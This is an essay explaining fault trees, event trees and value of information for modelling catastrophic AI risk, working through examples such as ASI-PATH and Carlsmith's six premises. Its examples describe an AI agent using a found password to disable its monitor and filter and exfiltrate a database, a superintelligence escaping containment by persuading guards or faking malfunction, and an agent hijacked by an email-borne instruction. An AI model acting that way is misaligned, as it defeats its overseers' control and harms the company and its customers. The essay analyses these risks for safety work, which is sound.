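# Fault Trees, Event Trees and the Value of Information in Catastrophic AI Risk

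## What fault trees, event trees and value of information are for

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams engineers use to work out how an accident could happen and how likely it is. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. An event tree starts from one such event and works forwards to its possible outcomes. Value of information is a calculation from decision theory of how much better a choice would turn out, on average, if the person making it first learned some uncertain fact. Nuclear regulators and space agencies have long used both kinds of tree. Over roughly the past ten years, a small group of researchers has applied them to the possibility that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe.

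The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases. As of October 2026 there has been no AI catastrophe on anything like a global scale, so there are no cases to count, and their absence is weak evidence of safety. Even at a constant rate of 0.3 catastrophes a year, about one decade in twenty would pass without one. AI systems also change a great deal from year to year, so the rate may change too. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, adds another problem, the observation selection effect. If a catastrophe had destroyed civilisation, there might be nobody left to record it, so survivors' records would show no such catastrophe whatever the true rate was.

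Even without better records, a foundation has to choose between research projects, a company has to choose which safeguards to build before it releases a system, and a regulator has to choose what to require of both. Some choices need no analysis, such as Baum's example of switching off the light when leaving a room, which helps a little against global warming and takes almost no effort. Analysis matters when money and attention are scarce, or when reducing one risk means giving up something else. For instance, restricting AI development might prevent a catastrophe but also forfeit large benefits, including help against other catastrophes.

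Lawmakers have begun to ask for this kind of analysis but have not settled how to do it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, write that California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all address loss of control over AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and they find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

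### Splitting an accident into parts

Nuclear engineers met the same difficulty in the 1960s. According to the online essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, experts recognised in 1966 that a core meltdown in a large reactor could break through the barriers meant to contain it. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, so they needed a probability. To estimate it, engineers split the accident into events they could study separately, such as a pump failing to start, and then recombined them.

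For example, suppose the owner of a small hotel wants to know how often a fire will spread through the building while the guests are asleep. This has never happened there, so the hotel's history doesn't help. But fire brigades know how often fires start in hotels, and inspectors know how often alarms and sprinklers fail. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a fire starts once in fifty years, the alarm fails to wake the guests one time in ten, and the sprinkler fails to put the fire out one time in twenty.

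An event tree starts from an *initiating event*, here the fire. The alarm and the sprinkler are *barriers*, safeguards that stop the sequence or make it less severe if they work. Each has a *failure probability*, the chance that it fails when needed. The tree branches at each barrier, and every path finishes in an *end state*.

| Alarm | Sprinkler | End state | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | guests leave, little damage | 0.0171 |
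| works | fails | guests leave, hotel burns | 0.0009 |
| fails | works | guests sleep on, fire goes out | 0.0019 |
| fails | fails | guests sleep on, fire spreads | 0.0001 |

The last figure is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or once in 10,000 years. No hotel has been open long enough to observe that rate directly, but people could observe each number in the product.

A fault tree starts with the same disaster and works back to its causes. The disaster is the *top event*, at the top of the diagram. Below it is a *gate*, the logical rule that connects an event to its causes. Here it is an AND gate, because the disaster requires the fire to start and both the alarm and the sprinkler to fail. The alarm's failure has an OR gate, because either a dead battery or a guest taping over the detector is enough to cause it. The events at the bottom are *basic events*, which the analyst gives probabilities and does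 not break down further. A *parameter* is any number used as an input to the model, such as a failure probability or, when the owner is considering repairs, the price of a new sprinkler pump. Analysts often use the two trees together, with an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each barrier in it.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the overall practice of estimating how likely and how severe accidents are by modelling the sequences of events that lead to them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 account of risk, which consists of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

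These methods assume a system whose parts can be named and studied. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise analysts who want a probability to stop subdividing when they reach failures for which they can obtain data. They also call it futile to analyse something that nobody can clearly identify. Their example is Dante's Inferno, which is divided into levels but is not a system in the way that a house's plumbing is. Much of the disagreement over using these methods for AI is about whether an AI catastrophe can be divided into clearly identifiable parts. In Jackson and colleagues' view, the fields differ because engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a reactor or a spacecraft fails, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended surroundings.

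Anyone who funds one safeguard over another already relies on some picture of how the catastrophe would unfold, and a tree lets other people examine and criticise that picture. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* lists this among the early benefits in nuclear power, where reviewers became able to criticise particular data sources and modelling choices. This is a good reason to draw a tree, but a weaker reason to believe the probability it gives for the catastrophe.

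### Frequency, probability and ignorance

The hotel's 0.02 fires a year is a *frequency*, a count of events per unit of time. Frequencies can exceed one, since a large city has many fires a year. A *probability* lies between zero and one and belongs to a stated event, usually over a stated period. If events occur independently at a constant rate of $f$ per year, the probability of at least one in $T$ years is

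$$P = 1 - e^{-fT}.$$

The hotel's chance of at least one fire in fifty years is therefore $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%, rather than the 100% you would get by multiplying the annual rate by 50. For very rare events, multiplying is accurate enough. The disaster in the last row of the table has a probability of about 0.0001 × 50, or 0.5%, over the same fifty years.

AI risk models often give the probability of an event by some date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI systems by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Such a figure is a degree of belief, because the years to 2070 will happen only once and there is no long run of cases to count. Touzet and colleagues recommend treating experts' probabilities this way, as beliefs to be revised in light of new evidence, because long-run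 frequencies are often unavailable for rare events.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The multiplication in the hotel example needs one:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{alarm fails}) \times P(\text{sprinkler fails, given that the alarm fails}).$$

The table used one in twenty for the second factor, which assumes that the sprinkler is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed. But an owner who lets the alarm's batteries die has probably not serviced the sprinkler pump either. If the sprinkler fails half the time when the alarm has failed, the disaster comes once in 1,000 years, ten times as often, even though the alarm fails no more often than before.

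Finally, there are two kinds of uncertainty. Whether a fire starts this year is largely chance, and no amount of study would let the owner predict the date. Uncertainty about whether a sprinkler fails one time in twenty or one time in three is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and an inspector could reduce it in an afternoon. Touzet and colleagues find that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. They attribute it to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the systems, and the way developers make them, by fitting billions of values to data instead of assembling parts with known functions.

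Carlsmith's third premise, for example, holds that AI systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. This is uncertain mostly because nobody yet knows the engineering facts, not because the outcome depends on chance. Research might settle it, so it makes sense to ask what that research would be worth.

### Where the methods came from

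H. A. Watson and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the US Air Force, to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Vesely and colleagues report that three trees gave an overview of the whole missile system, one of which had accidental ignition of the motor as its top event. Jackson and colleagues credit the nuclear industry with the invention, but *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's version of the manual, traces it to the aerospace and missile programmes. Event trees date from the Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of nuclear power plants published in 1975, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale application of both methods. One technical adviser asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?",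 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. Value of information came from business schools and statistics. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the theory at Harvard in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and the engineer Ronald Howard gave it a general form in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory".

### What counts as a catastrophe

A fault tree needs a single top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if this event is too general, and too narrow if it is too specific. People who model AI risk have chosen very different top events.

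The most extreme catastrophe is human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes pathways to it and deliberately assigns them no probabilities. Baum sets the threshold at the collapse of modern global civilisation. Carlsmith's argument moves through three successive levels of harm: AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, uses a much lower threshold, counting a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

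Loss of human control is harder to define. Stix and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes several ways of losing control, such as when people can no longer set or reset a system's goals, and it looks separately at control by coordinated groups and by humanity as a whole. Touzet and colleagues sketch a *bow-tie*, a diagram that joins a fault tree of causes to an event tree of consequences. Their central event is loss of control over a powerful AI agent, and global catastrophe is only one of its possible consequences.

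In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) present a fault tree for artificial superintelligence, which is AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They do not define "major global catastrophe", except to say that the mere existence of a superintelligence that could dominate the world does not count as one. They call this position contestable but adopt it as a reasonable starting point because much of the existing discussion assumes it.

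The choice of top event changes the answer. If an AI system held all the real power but treated people well, no catastrophe would have occurred on Barrett and Baum's tree, but the top event would have occurred on a tree headed by loss of control. Two analysts could agree about every fact of that future and still publish different probabilities, so a comparison of their numbers has to start with the top event each one chose.

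### The order of work

The first step is to draw the tree, which can be useful even without numbers. Barrett and Baum stopped there because they judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The next step is to get the numbers from records, tests, near misses or expert opinion. AI developers already publish scores for what their systems can do, but Touzet and colleagues insist that such a score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because the harm also depends on who uses the system and against what target.

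Most of the numbers will be uncertain, so the analyst carries that uncertainty through the tree and gives the hotel's owner a range instead of a single figure such as "once in 10,000 years". The analyst then ranks the inputs by how much they matter. In the hotel example, halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, so the ranking depends on which number is least certain and which the owner can change most cheaply.

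The last question is which inputs are worth learning before the decision. Inspecting the sprinkler has no value for the decision if the owner would replace the pump whatever the inspector found, but it may be worth a good deal if a clean report would save the cost of a new pump. Vesely and colleagues illustrate research that isn't guided by the decision with the example of a Professor Jones, senior and well funded, who starts on a relevant topic but follows one interesting question after another, moving further from what the decision needs. At the deadline, Jones still lacks the essential facts, which the same effort could have supplied if properly directed.

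## Building a fault tree of an AI catastrophe

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes down the top event, lists its possible immediate causes, and joins them with an OR gate or an AND gate. The analyst then repeats this for each cause, stopping at events whose probability someone could estimate.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, work inside the company's network, where it can read the customer database. A second AI system monitors the agent and halts it if its actions look suspicious, and a filter blocks large transfers to outside addresses. The company wants to know how likely it is that the agent will send the database to an outside server within a year. For that to happen, the agent has to attempt the transfer, the monitor has to let it continue, and the filter has to let the data through. Each safeguard can fail by itself, but an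 agent that found an administrator's password could also switch both of them off. With invented probabilities, the tree looks like this:

- The agent sends the database to an outside server: AND
  - *A*: the agent attempts the transfer (0.2)
  - The monitor does not halt the agent: OR
    - *M*: the monitor judges the transfer harmless (0.1)
    - *P*: a file the agent can read contains an administrator's password (0.05)
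  - The filter does not block the transfer: OR
    - *F*: the filter has the wrong settings (0.1)
    - *P*: a file the agent can read contains an administrator's password (0.05)

Stamatelatos and colleagues call the rule for each step "think small". In one of their examples, a signal passes through a device D to a receiver E, and the top event is that E gets no signal. The immediate cause is that D sends no signal. If the analyst wrote instead that D receives no signal, the tree would miss the case in which D receives a good signal but is itself broken. Under their "no miracles" rule, if a component's normal operation would carry the accident forward, the analyst assumes that it works normally. The company therefore can't assume that a chance server crash will interrupt the transfer.

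The wording of the top event also affects the gates. Suppose a pipe has two valves, one after the other. If the accident is that no water arrives, one blocked valve is enough, so the gate is an OR. If the accident is that water arrives when it shouldn't, both valves have to let it through, so the gate is an AND. The same is true of the company's safeguards. Both have to fail for the database to get out, but one overcautious safeguard is enough to stop the agent from doing useful work.

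Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees that are too deep than too shallow. A valve has over a hundred parts, and hardly anyone has failure data for each of them. But the tree has to go deep enough to show where two branches depend on the same thing. If the company's analyst had stopped at "the monitor does not halt the agent" and "the filter does not block the transfer", the password would not have appeared in the tree.

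### The arithmetic of gates

For independent events with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, an AND gate multiplies:

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

For an OR gate, it is easiest to work out the chance that none of the events happens and subtract it from one:

$$P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The monitor therefore fails to halt the agent with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.145$. Engineers often just add the probabilities, which here gives 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and call this the *rare-event approximation*. It always errs on the high side, because it counts twice the cases in which both events happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1, as they usually are for pumps and valves. With larger probabilities, the error can be large. Five independent causes with probability 0.3 each add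 up to 1.5, which isn't a probability, whereas the exact formula gives 0.83. An analyst who thinks the events in an AI tree are fairly likely should use the exact formula.

### An event that appears twice

Working up the company's tree one gate at a time gives $0.2 \times 0.145 \times 0.145$, or about 0.0042. This figure is wrong because the same password appears under both safeguards, and the multiplication treats it as two unrelated events.

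Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, puts this right. Write $+$ for OR and $\cdot$ for AND. The top event is then

$$T = A \cdot (M + P) \cdot (F + P).$$

Multiplying out the two brackets gives

$$(M + P)\cdot(F + P) = M \cdot F + M \cdot P + P \cdot F + P \cdot P.$$

Here $P \cdot P$ is just $P$, since "the password is in the file and the password is in the file" says nothing more than the first half does. The terms $M \cdot P$ and $P \cdot F$ then drop out, because $P$ has already happened in every case they describe. What remains is

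$$T = A \cdot P + A \cdot M \cdot F.$$

Each term is a *minimal cut set*, a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one of them were removed. The agent can get the database out if it makes the attempt and there is a password to find, or if it makes the attempt and both safeguards fail for separate reasons.

We can get the exact probability by splitting the cases so that they don't overlap. Either the password is in the file (0.05), or it isn't and both safeguards fail anyway ($0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$). These sum to 0.0595, and multiplying by the 0.2 chance of an attempt gives 0.0119. This is nearly three times the figure from the gate-by-gate calculation, which squared the password's 0.05 as if the agent had to find two different passwords. Adding the probabilities of the two minimal cut sets gives 0.012, so the rare-event approximation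 works well here.

The cut sets also help the company decide what to fix. A perfect filter would lower the 0.012 only to 0.010, because the agent could still switch it off. Removing the password from the file would lower it to 0.002.

Ignoring a repeated event can also make the calculated probability too high. A University of Nottingham presentation on fault trees describes a system with the minimal cut sets $B \cdot D$ and $A \cdot B \cdot C$, so $B$ appears twice under an OR gate. If all four events have a probability of 0.3, treating the two sets as independent gives 0.115. The exact answer is 0.109, because the two sets tend to happen together and the OR gate needs only one of them. Redrawing the tree as $B \cdot (D + A \cdot C)$ keeps its meaning but uses $B$ only once, which makes the gate-by-gate calculation correct. Trees that look different can therefore be equivalent, and comparing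 their minimal cut sets is a good way to check.

Large engineering trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, and the software usually discards the least probable ones. Minimal cut sets can also be used to find the causes of a failure that has already happened, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how.

### The ASI-PATH model

Barrett and Baum call their tree the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model, or ASI-PATH. It covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a *seed AI*, a system that can improve its own software or hardware. Each improved version builds a better one, and this process, called the *takeoff*, ends in one or more superintelligences. A superintelligence then gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for "complete world domination",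 and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

The top event is the catastrophe. An AND gate connects it to two conditions: a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these requires three further conditions.

| Upper condition | Condition below it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Self-improvement can't get that far, or people can't start it |
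| | People create a seed AI | Nobody builds one |
| | Containment fails | Something stops the takeoff, or keeps the superintelligence from gaining the advantage |
| Its actions are unsafe | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Developers give it safe goals |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | It becomes cooperative by itself |
| | Nothing deters it | It concludes that causing harm is against its own interests |

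All six conditions are necessary, so making any one of them false would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Researchers dispute several of them. Some doubt that people could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, let alone one that improves itself into a superintelligence. Others have argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic for game-theoretic reasons. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro disagrees. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to play chess well could still cause a catastrophe by hoarding the world's resources to improve its play. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage, which would make the last condition in the table certain.

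Uncertainty about the first condition is purely epistemic, since takeoff to superintelligence is either possible or it isn't. The probability assigned to this condition still multiplies the whole result. If two analysts assign it 0.9 and 0.09 but agree about everything else, their catastrophe probabilities will differ by a factor of ten.

*Creating the seed AI.* Barrett and Baum divide seed AIs into novel designs, whole brain emulations (digital copies of a human brain) and other types. A novel design might have general intelligence at about the human level, be worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research, or borrow part of its design from the brain. Any one of these is enough. A whole brain emulation needs three steps to succeed: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a digital description, and running the description as a simulation.

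*Failed containment.* In one part of this branch, limits on the takeoff fail. This might happen in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which is gradual. In either case the AI might gain more hardware, better hardware or better software. In the other part, the resulting superintelligence is not contained. Its developers may have built it without containment, perhaps because they believed containment wouldn't work or wanted the AI to gain the advantage. Or it may escape, for instance by persuading its guards to let it out, or by pretending to malfunction so that they open it up for repair.

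*Unsafe goals.* Barrett and Baum found two main approaches to making an AI's goals safe. One is to prove mathematically, before launch, that the safety measures are correct. The other is to train the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, somewhat as parents raise a child. A third node covers any other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the developers carry it out wrongly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 basic events. The three approaches belong under an AND gate. Since "nobody attempts it" counts as a failure, an OR gate would imply that skipping the proof made the goals unsafe even if the training had worked.

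These branches are not independent. Training an AI while it improves itself requires a soft takeoff, so the speed of takeoff affects both containment and safe goals. Building the seed AI earlier might make the takeoff slower and easier to contain, but it would leave less time to work out how to make the goals safe. Estimating the six conditions separately and multiplying the probabilities would risk repeating the mistake with the password. Even six conditions give fifteen pairs to check for dependence. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume independence, usually without justification.

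### "Other" nodes and interventions

Several parts of ASI-PATH include nodes labelled "other" because an OR gate is only correct if the causes under it cover every way the event could happen. A node such as "other seed AI" makes the list complete by definition. This causes no difficulty while the tree has no numbers, but anyone who adds probabilities has to assign one to something nobody has described. Leaving the node out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

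Barrett and Baum also show what people could do to reduce the risk. For this they borrow from *influence diagrams*, in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. Boxes for choices are *decision nodes*, and ASI-PATH has five:

- Review boards, which would steer or stop risky research projects, affect each route to a seed AI and the chance that developers use no containment.
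- Enhancing human abilities affects soft takeoffs, where enhanced people might keep up with the AI for a while. In a hard takeoff they would be too slow.
- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI system itself, affects the chance of escape.
- Enforcement, in which other AI systems hold the superintelligence back, also affects the chance of escape.
- Encouraging safety research affects all 30 ways of failing to make the goals safe.

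Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each basic event, rather than a single arrow to "people create a seed AI", because an intervention may work well on one route and badly on another. Review boards, for instance, might be more effective against a brain-inspired AI, which could require a large dedicated project, than against an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. Suppose the first route has a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.5, so that the chance of at least one is 0.55. If the boards halve the first probability, the total falls only to 0.525. If they could halve the second, the total would fall to 0.325.

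An intervention can also increase the risk. For example, enhanced people might build an unsafe superintelligence. Barrett and Baum say that their selection of arrows is illustrative. Anyone comparing the interventions would have to add their harmful effects too.

### Why the tree has no probabilities

Barrett and Baum treat every event as true or false, because estimating the tree's uncertain parameters rigorously would have needed much more research. They call this estimation delicate, list it as important future work, and argue that uncertainty is a reason to quantify carefully rather than not at all.

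I think the caution was justified, given how some of the basic events are worded.

 

Stamatelatos and colleagues ask for a precise statement of what the fault is and when it occurs. "Theory failure during takeoff" is much too vague to meet that standard, and two experts asked for its probability might have different events in mind. Touzet and colleagues recommend building scenarios from the start so that they can be quantified later. Parts of ASI-PATH would need rewriting before anyone could quantify them.

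Even without numbers, the tree shows which early events would be worth monitoring, where an intervention might help, and which points are most uncertain, including the logic of the tree itself.

### Doubt about the gates

Barrett and Baum draw the goals branch a second time, arranged by specific safety measures. One group covers measures that developers build in before launch: goals that will be safe after takeoff, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to later training, and anything else. The other covers measures that people take during takeoff. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one successful measure would be enough or all of them were needed, so they labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?".

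The tree describes failure, so the gates can seem to be the wrong way round. An AND gate is the hopeful case, because the goals become unsafe only if every measure fails, so one working measure is enough for safety. With an OR gate, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so every measure has to work.

Suppose two measures each fail with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Under an AND gate, the goals are unsafe with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Under an OR gate, the probability is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$. Changing one measure's failure probability could not make up this difference. The AND result would rise only to 0.3 if one measure were certain to fail, and the OR result would fall only to 0.3 if one measure were certain to work.

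The range is wider still with both of Barrett and Baum's uncertain gates. In this example, each of the four measures before launch has a failure probability of 0.3, and so do the measures during takeoff taken together.

| Gate joining the four measures before launch | Gate joining the two groups | Probability that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.002 |
| OR | AND | 0.23 |
| AND | OR | 0.31 |
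| OR | OR | 0.83 |

Every input is the same in all four rows, yet the highest answer is more than 300 times the lowest.

Barrett and Baum suggest handling this by assigning a probability to each combination of gates. If all four rows were equally likely, the average would be 0.34. That is a legitimate probability for someone who is that unsure, but an analyst who reported only the average would hide that the answer depends mostly on an unsettled question about how the measures work together. Barrett and Baum single out that question as worth researching.

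The right logic may also combine AND and OR gates. By their own account, safe goals may be useless if they don't stay stable, while an AI that is open to training may need neither safe nor stable goals at launch. Setting aside the "anything else" measure, the developers' preparations would then fail if openness to training failed *and* either safe goals or stable goals failed. If each measure has a 0.3 probability of failing, the probability that the preparations fail is $0.3 \times 0.51$, or about 0.15. For the same three measures, a single AND gate gives 0.027 and a single OR gate gives 0.66, so the analyst would have to redraw the branch rather than just try both gates.

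A similar doubt affects the containment branch, although Barrett and Baum don't point it out. They write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but then restate this as a superintelligence emerging *and* escaping control. Their definitions support the second version, because there is no superintelligence to contain if the limits hold, and the superintelligence never gains its advantage if containment holds. Someone who coded the first version would get 0.51 instead of 0.09 with the same inputs as before.

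### What the model assumes and leaves out

ASI-PATH takes its structure from earlier literature, above all Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. In much of that work, the expected danger was an AI that improved itself until it could dominate the world. Every path to catastrophe in the model therefore includes a seed AI, a takeoff and a decisive advantage. The model also assumes that people can no longer affect the AI's goals once the takeoff is over.

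Many scenarios that risk modellers now study don't fit this pattern. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on misuse, such as using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, which doesn't require superintelligence. ASI-PATH includes human adversaries only as people who interfere with a superintelligence's goals. Jackson and colleagues also describe failures that spread through interactions among several AI agents. The tree also has no place for AI systems that gain power gradually without any one of them holding a decisive advantage.

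Barrett and Baum acknowledge this restriction, saying that other AI scenarios could also do great harm, and they call their model version 1.0 because they expect it to change. Even with perfect inputs, the tree would give the probability of only one kind of AI catastrophe, and the probability of any AI catastrophe is at least as high.

Adding branches would fix some of these omissions, but researchers also disagree about whether a fault tree is the right structure. Barrett and Baum argue that the risk from superintelligence, however new, involves people, technologies and sequences of events, as other technological risks do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees but sets them aside on methodological grounds, favouring methods that start from how people and organisations are supposed to control a system and then look for ways that control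 could become unsafe. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which structure suits which kind of AI risk.

One difficulty is that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system in a given configuration, whereas ASI-PATH is about an AI that keeps changing itself. An ordinary AND gate also doesn't represent the order of its events. Their manual has a special gate for events that must occur in a fixed sequence, but ASI-PATH uses ordinary gates, even though someone must build the seed AI before anyone can contain a superintelligence.

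## Event trees and chains of premises

To build an event tree like the one for the hotel fire, the analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens and then considers the barriers in the order the accident would reach them.

Suppose a company runs many AI agents, and about twice a year one of them starts copying customer records that its task doesn't require. (The figures in this example are invented.) A monitor should notice this and halt the agent, but detection fails with probability 0.2. If the monitor misses the copying, a filter on outgoing traffic should keep the records inside the company, but containment fails with probability 0.1.

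| Detection | Containment | End state | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | monitor halts the agent | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| fails | works | agent copies the records, but they stay inside | 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| fails | fails | records leave the company | 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The tree has three end states rather than four because the filter makes no difference once the monitor has halted the agent. Leaving out splits like this keeps a tree manageable, since ten barriers could otherwise produce 1,024 paths. Every initiating event finishes in exactly one end state, so the three frequencies must add up to 2 a year. A lower total means a path is missing, and a higher one means two end states overlap.

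The worst case happens about once in 25 years on average. The chance that it happens at least once in ten years is $1 - e^{-0.04 \times 10}$, or about 33%.

As with the hotel's sprinkler, each branch probability is conditional on the path so far, so testing the filter by itself can give the wrong number. Suppose the company stages 100 attempts and tries both safeguards on each one. The monitor misses 20 and the filter fails on 10, so the filter's overall failure rate is 0.1. The right number for the tree is the filter's failure rate on the 20 attempts that the monitor missed. If eight of the ten filter failures are among those 20, because the agent had encrypted the records and neither safeguard could read them, that rate is 8 out of 20, or 0.4. The worst case then happens an average of 0.16 times a year, and the chance of it happening at least once in ten years is 80%.

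### Joining the two kinds of tree

The 0.2 for detection can come from a fault tree whose top event is "the monitor does not detect the copying". If the monitor is off for maintenance 6% of the time and misjudges 15% of the copying it sees, an OR gate gives $1 - 0.94 \times 0.85$, or about 0.2. The filter can also have a fault tree, but its failure probability must be conditional on the monitor having failed. If the same maintenance also switches off the filter, calculating the two trees separately repeats the mistake with the password. The analyst should write the whole path as one Boolean expression and simplify it before putting in any numbers.

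A fault tree can also show what causes the initiating event. An agent might start copying records because someone hid a malicious instruction in an email, or because an employee described the task badly. This fault tree on the left, the copying in the middle and the event tree on the right form a bow-tie diagram, like the one Touzet and colleagues sketch for loss of control. Barriers make the central event rarer if they are on the left and limit its consequences if they are on the right.

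Suppose the company can afford one improvement. Screening emails would halve how often an agent starts copying records, and a better filter would halve the chance that containment fails. Either would cut the worst case from 0.04 a year to 0.02. Screening would also cut the cases in which the agent copies records that stay inside, from 0.36 a year to 0.18, while the better filter would raise them to 0.38, because it blocks records only after the agent has copied them.

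The analyst decides which event goes in the middle. If the analyst chose "records leave the company", the monitor and the filter would both move to the left side, and the right side would have to cover what happens next, such as whether thieves use the records.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios of AI risk don't usually cover the whole chain from the source of the danger to the harm. Carlsmith's argument does, and researchers have since built a software model on it. The argument can be read as one path through an event tree. The path starts from the present rather than from an event with a frequency, and at each of six points events either continue towards catastrophe or branch off.

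The premises concern what he calls APS systems, short for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

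| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Story gets this far | Story leaves the path here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
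| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Adding the figures in the last column gives 100%, as the end states of an event tree should. On these numbers, the chain is most likely to stop because nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and next most likely to stop because safe ones turn out not to be much harder to build.

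Carlsmith gives reasons for both branches. He puts 20% against the second premise mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning like an agent. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give some warning first, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But developers vary widely in how careful they are, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which fell far short of disempowering everyone.

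A full event tree would also follow the branches that leave the path, because some of them lead to catastrophe. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith doesn't develop these branches, so he treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them.

He also asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he put in low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, even though he used single figures rather than distributions of possible values. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In the 2022 note, he raised it to more than 10% without saying which premises had become more likely.

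### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that long chains of this kind tend to give probabilities that are too low, an error he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. According to Yudkowsky, whom Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, people estimate the later steps without really supposing that the earlier ones have come true, and they forget other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

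In Yudkowsky's example, the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump won it. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his initial opinion of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would think after watching Trump win the early contests.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three things have to go wrong, and all three depend on whether the institutions in charge are competent. If they are incompetent, each thing goes wrong with probability 0.9. If they are competent, the probability is 0.1. Nobody knows which is the case, so each possibility gets a probability of one half. Taken alone, each step then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the three gives 0.125. The correct answer is

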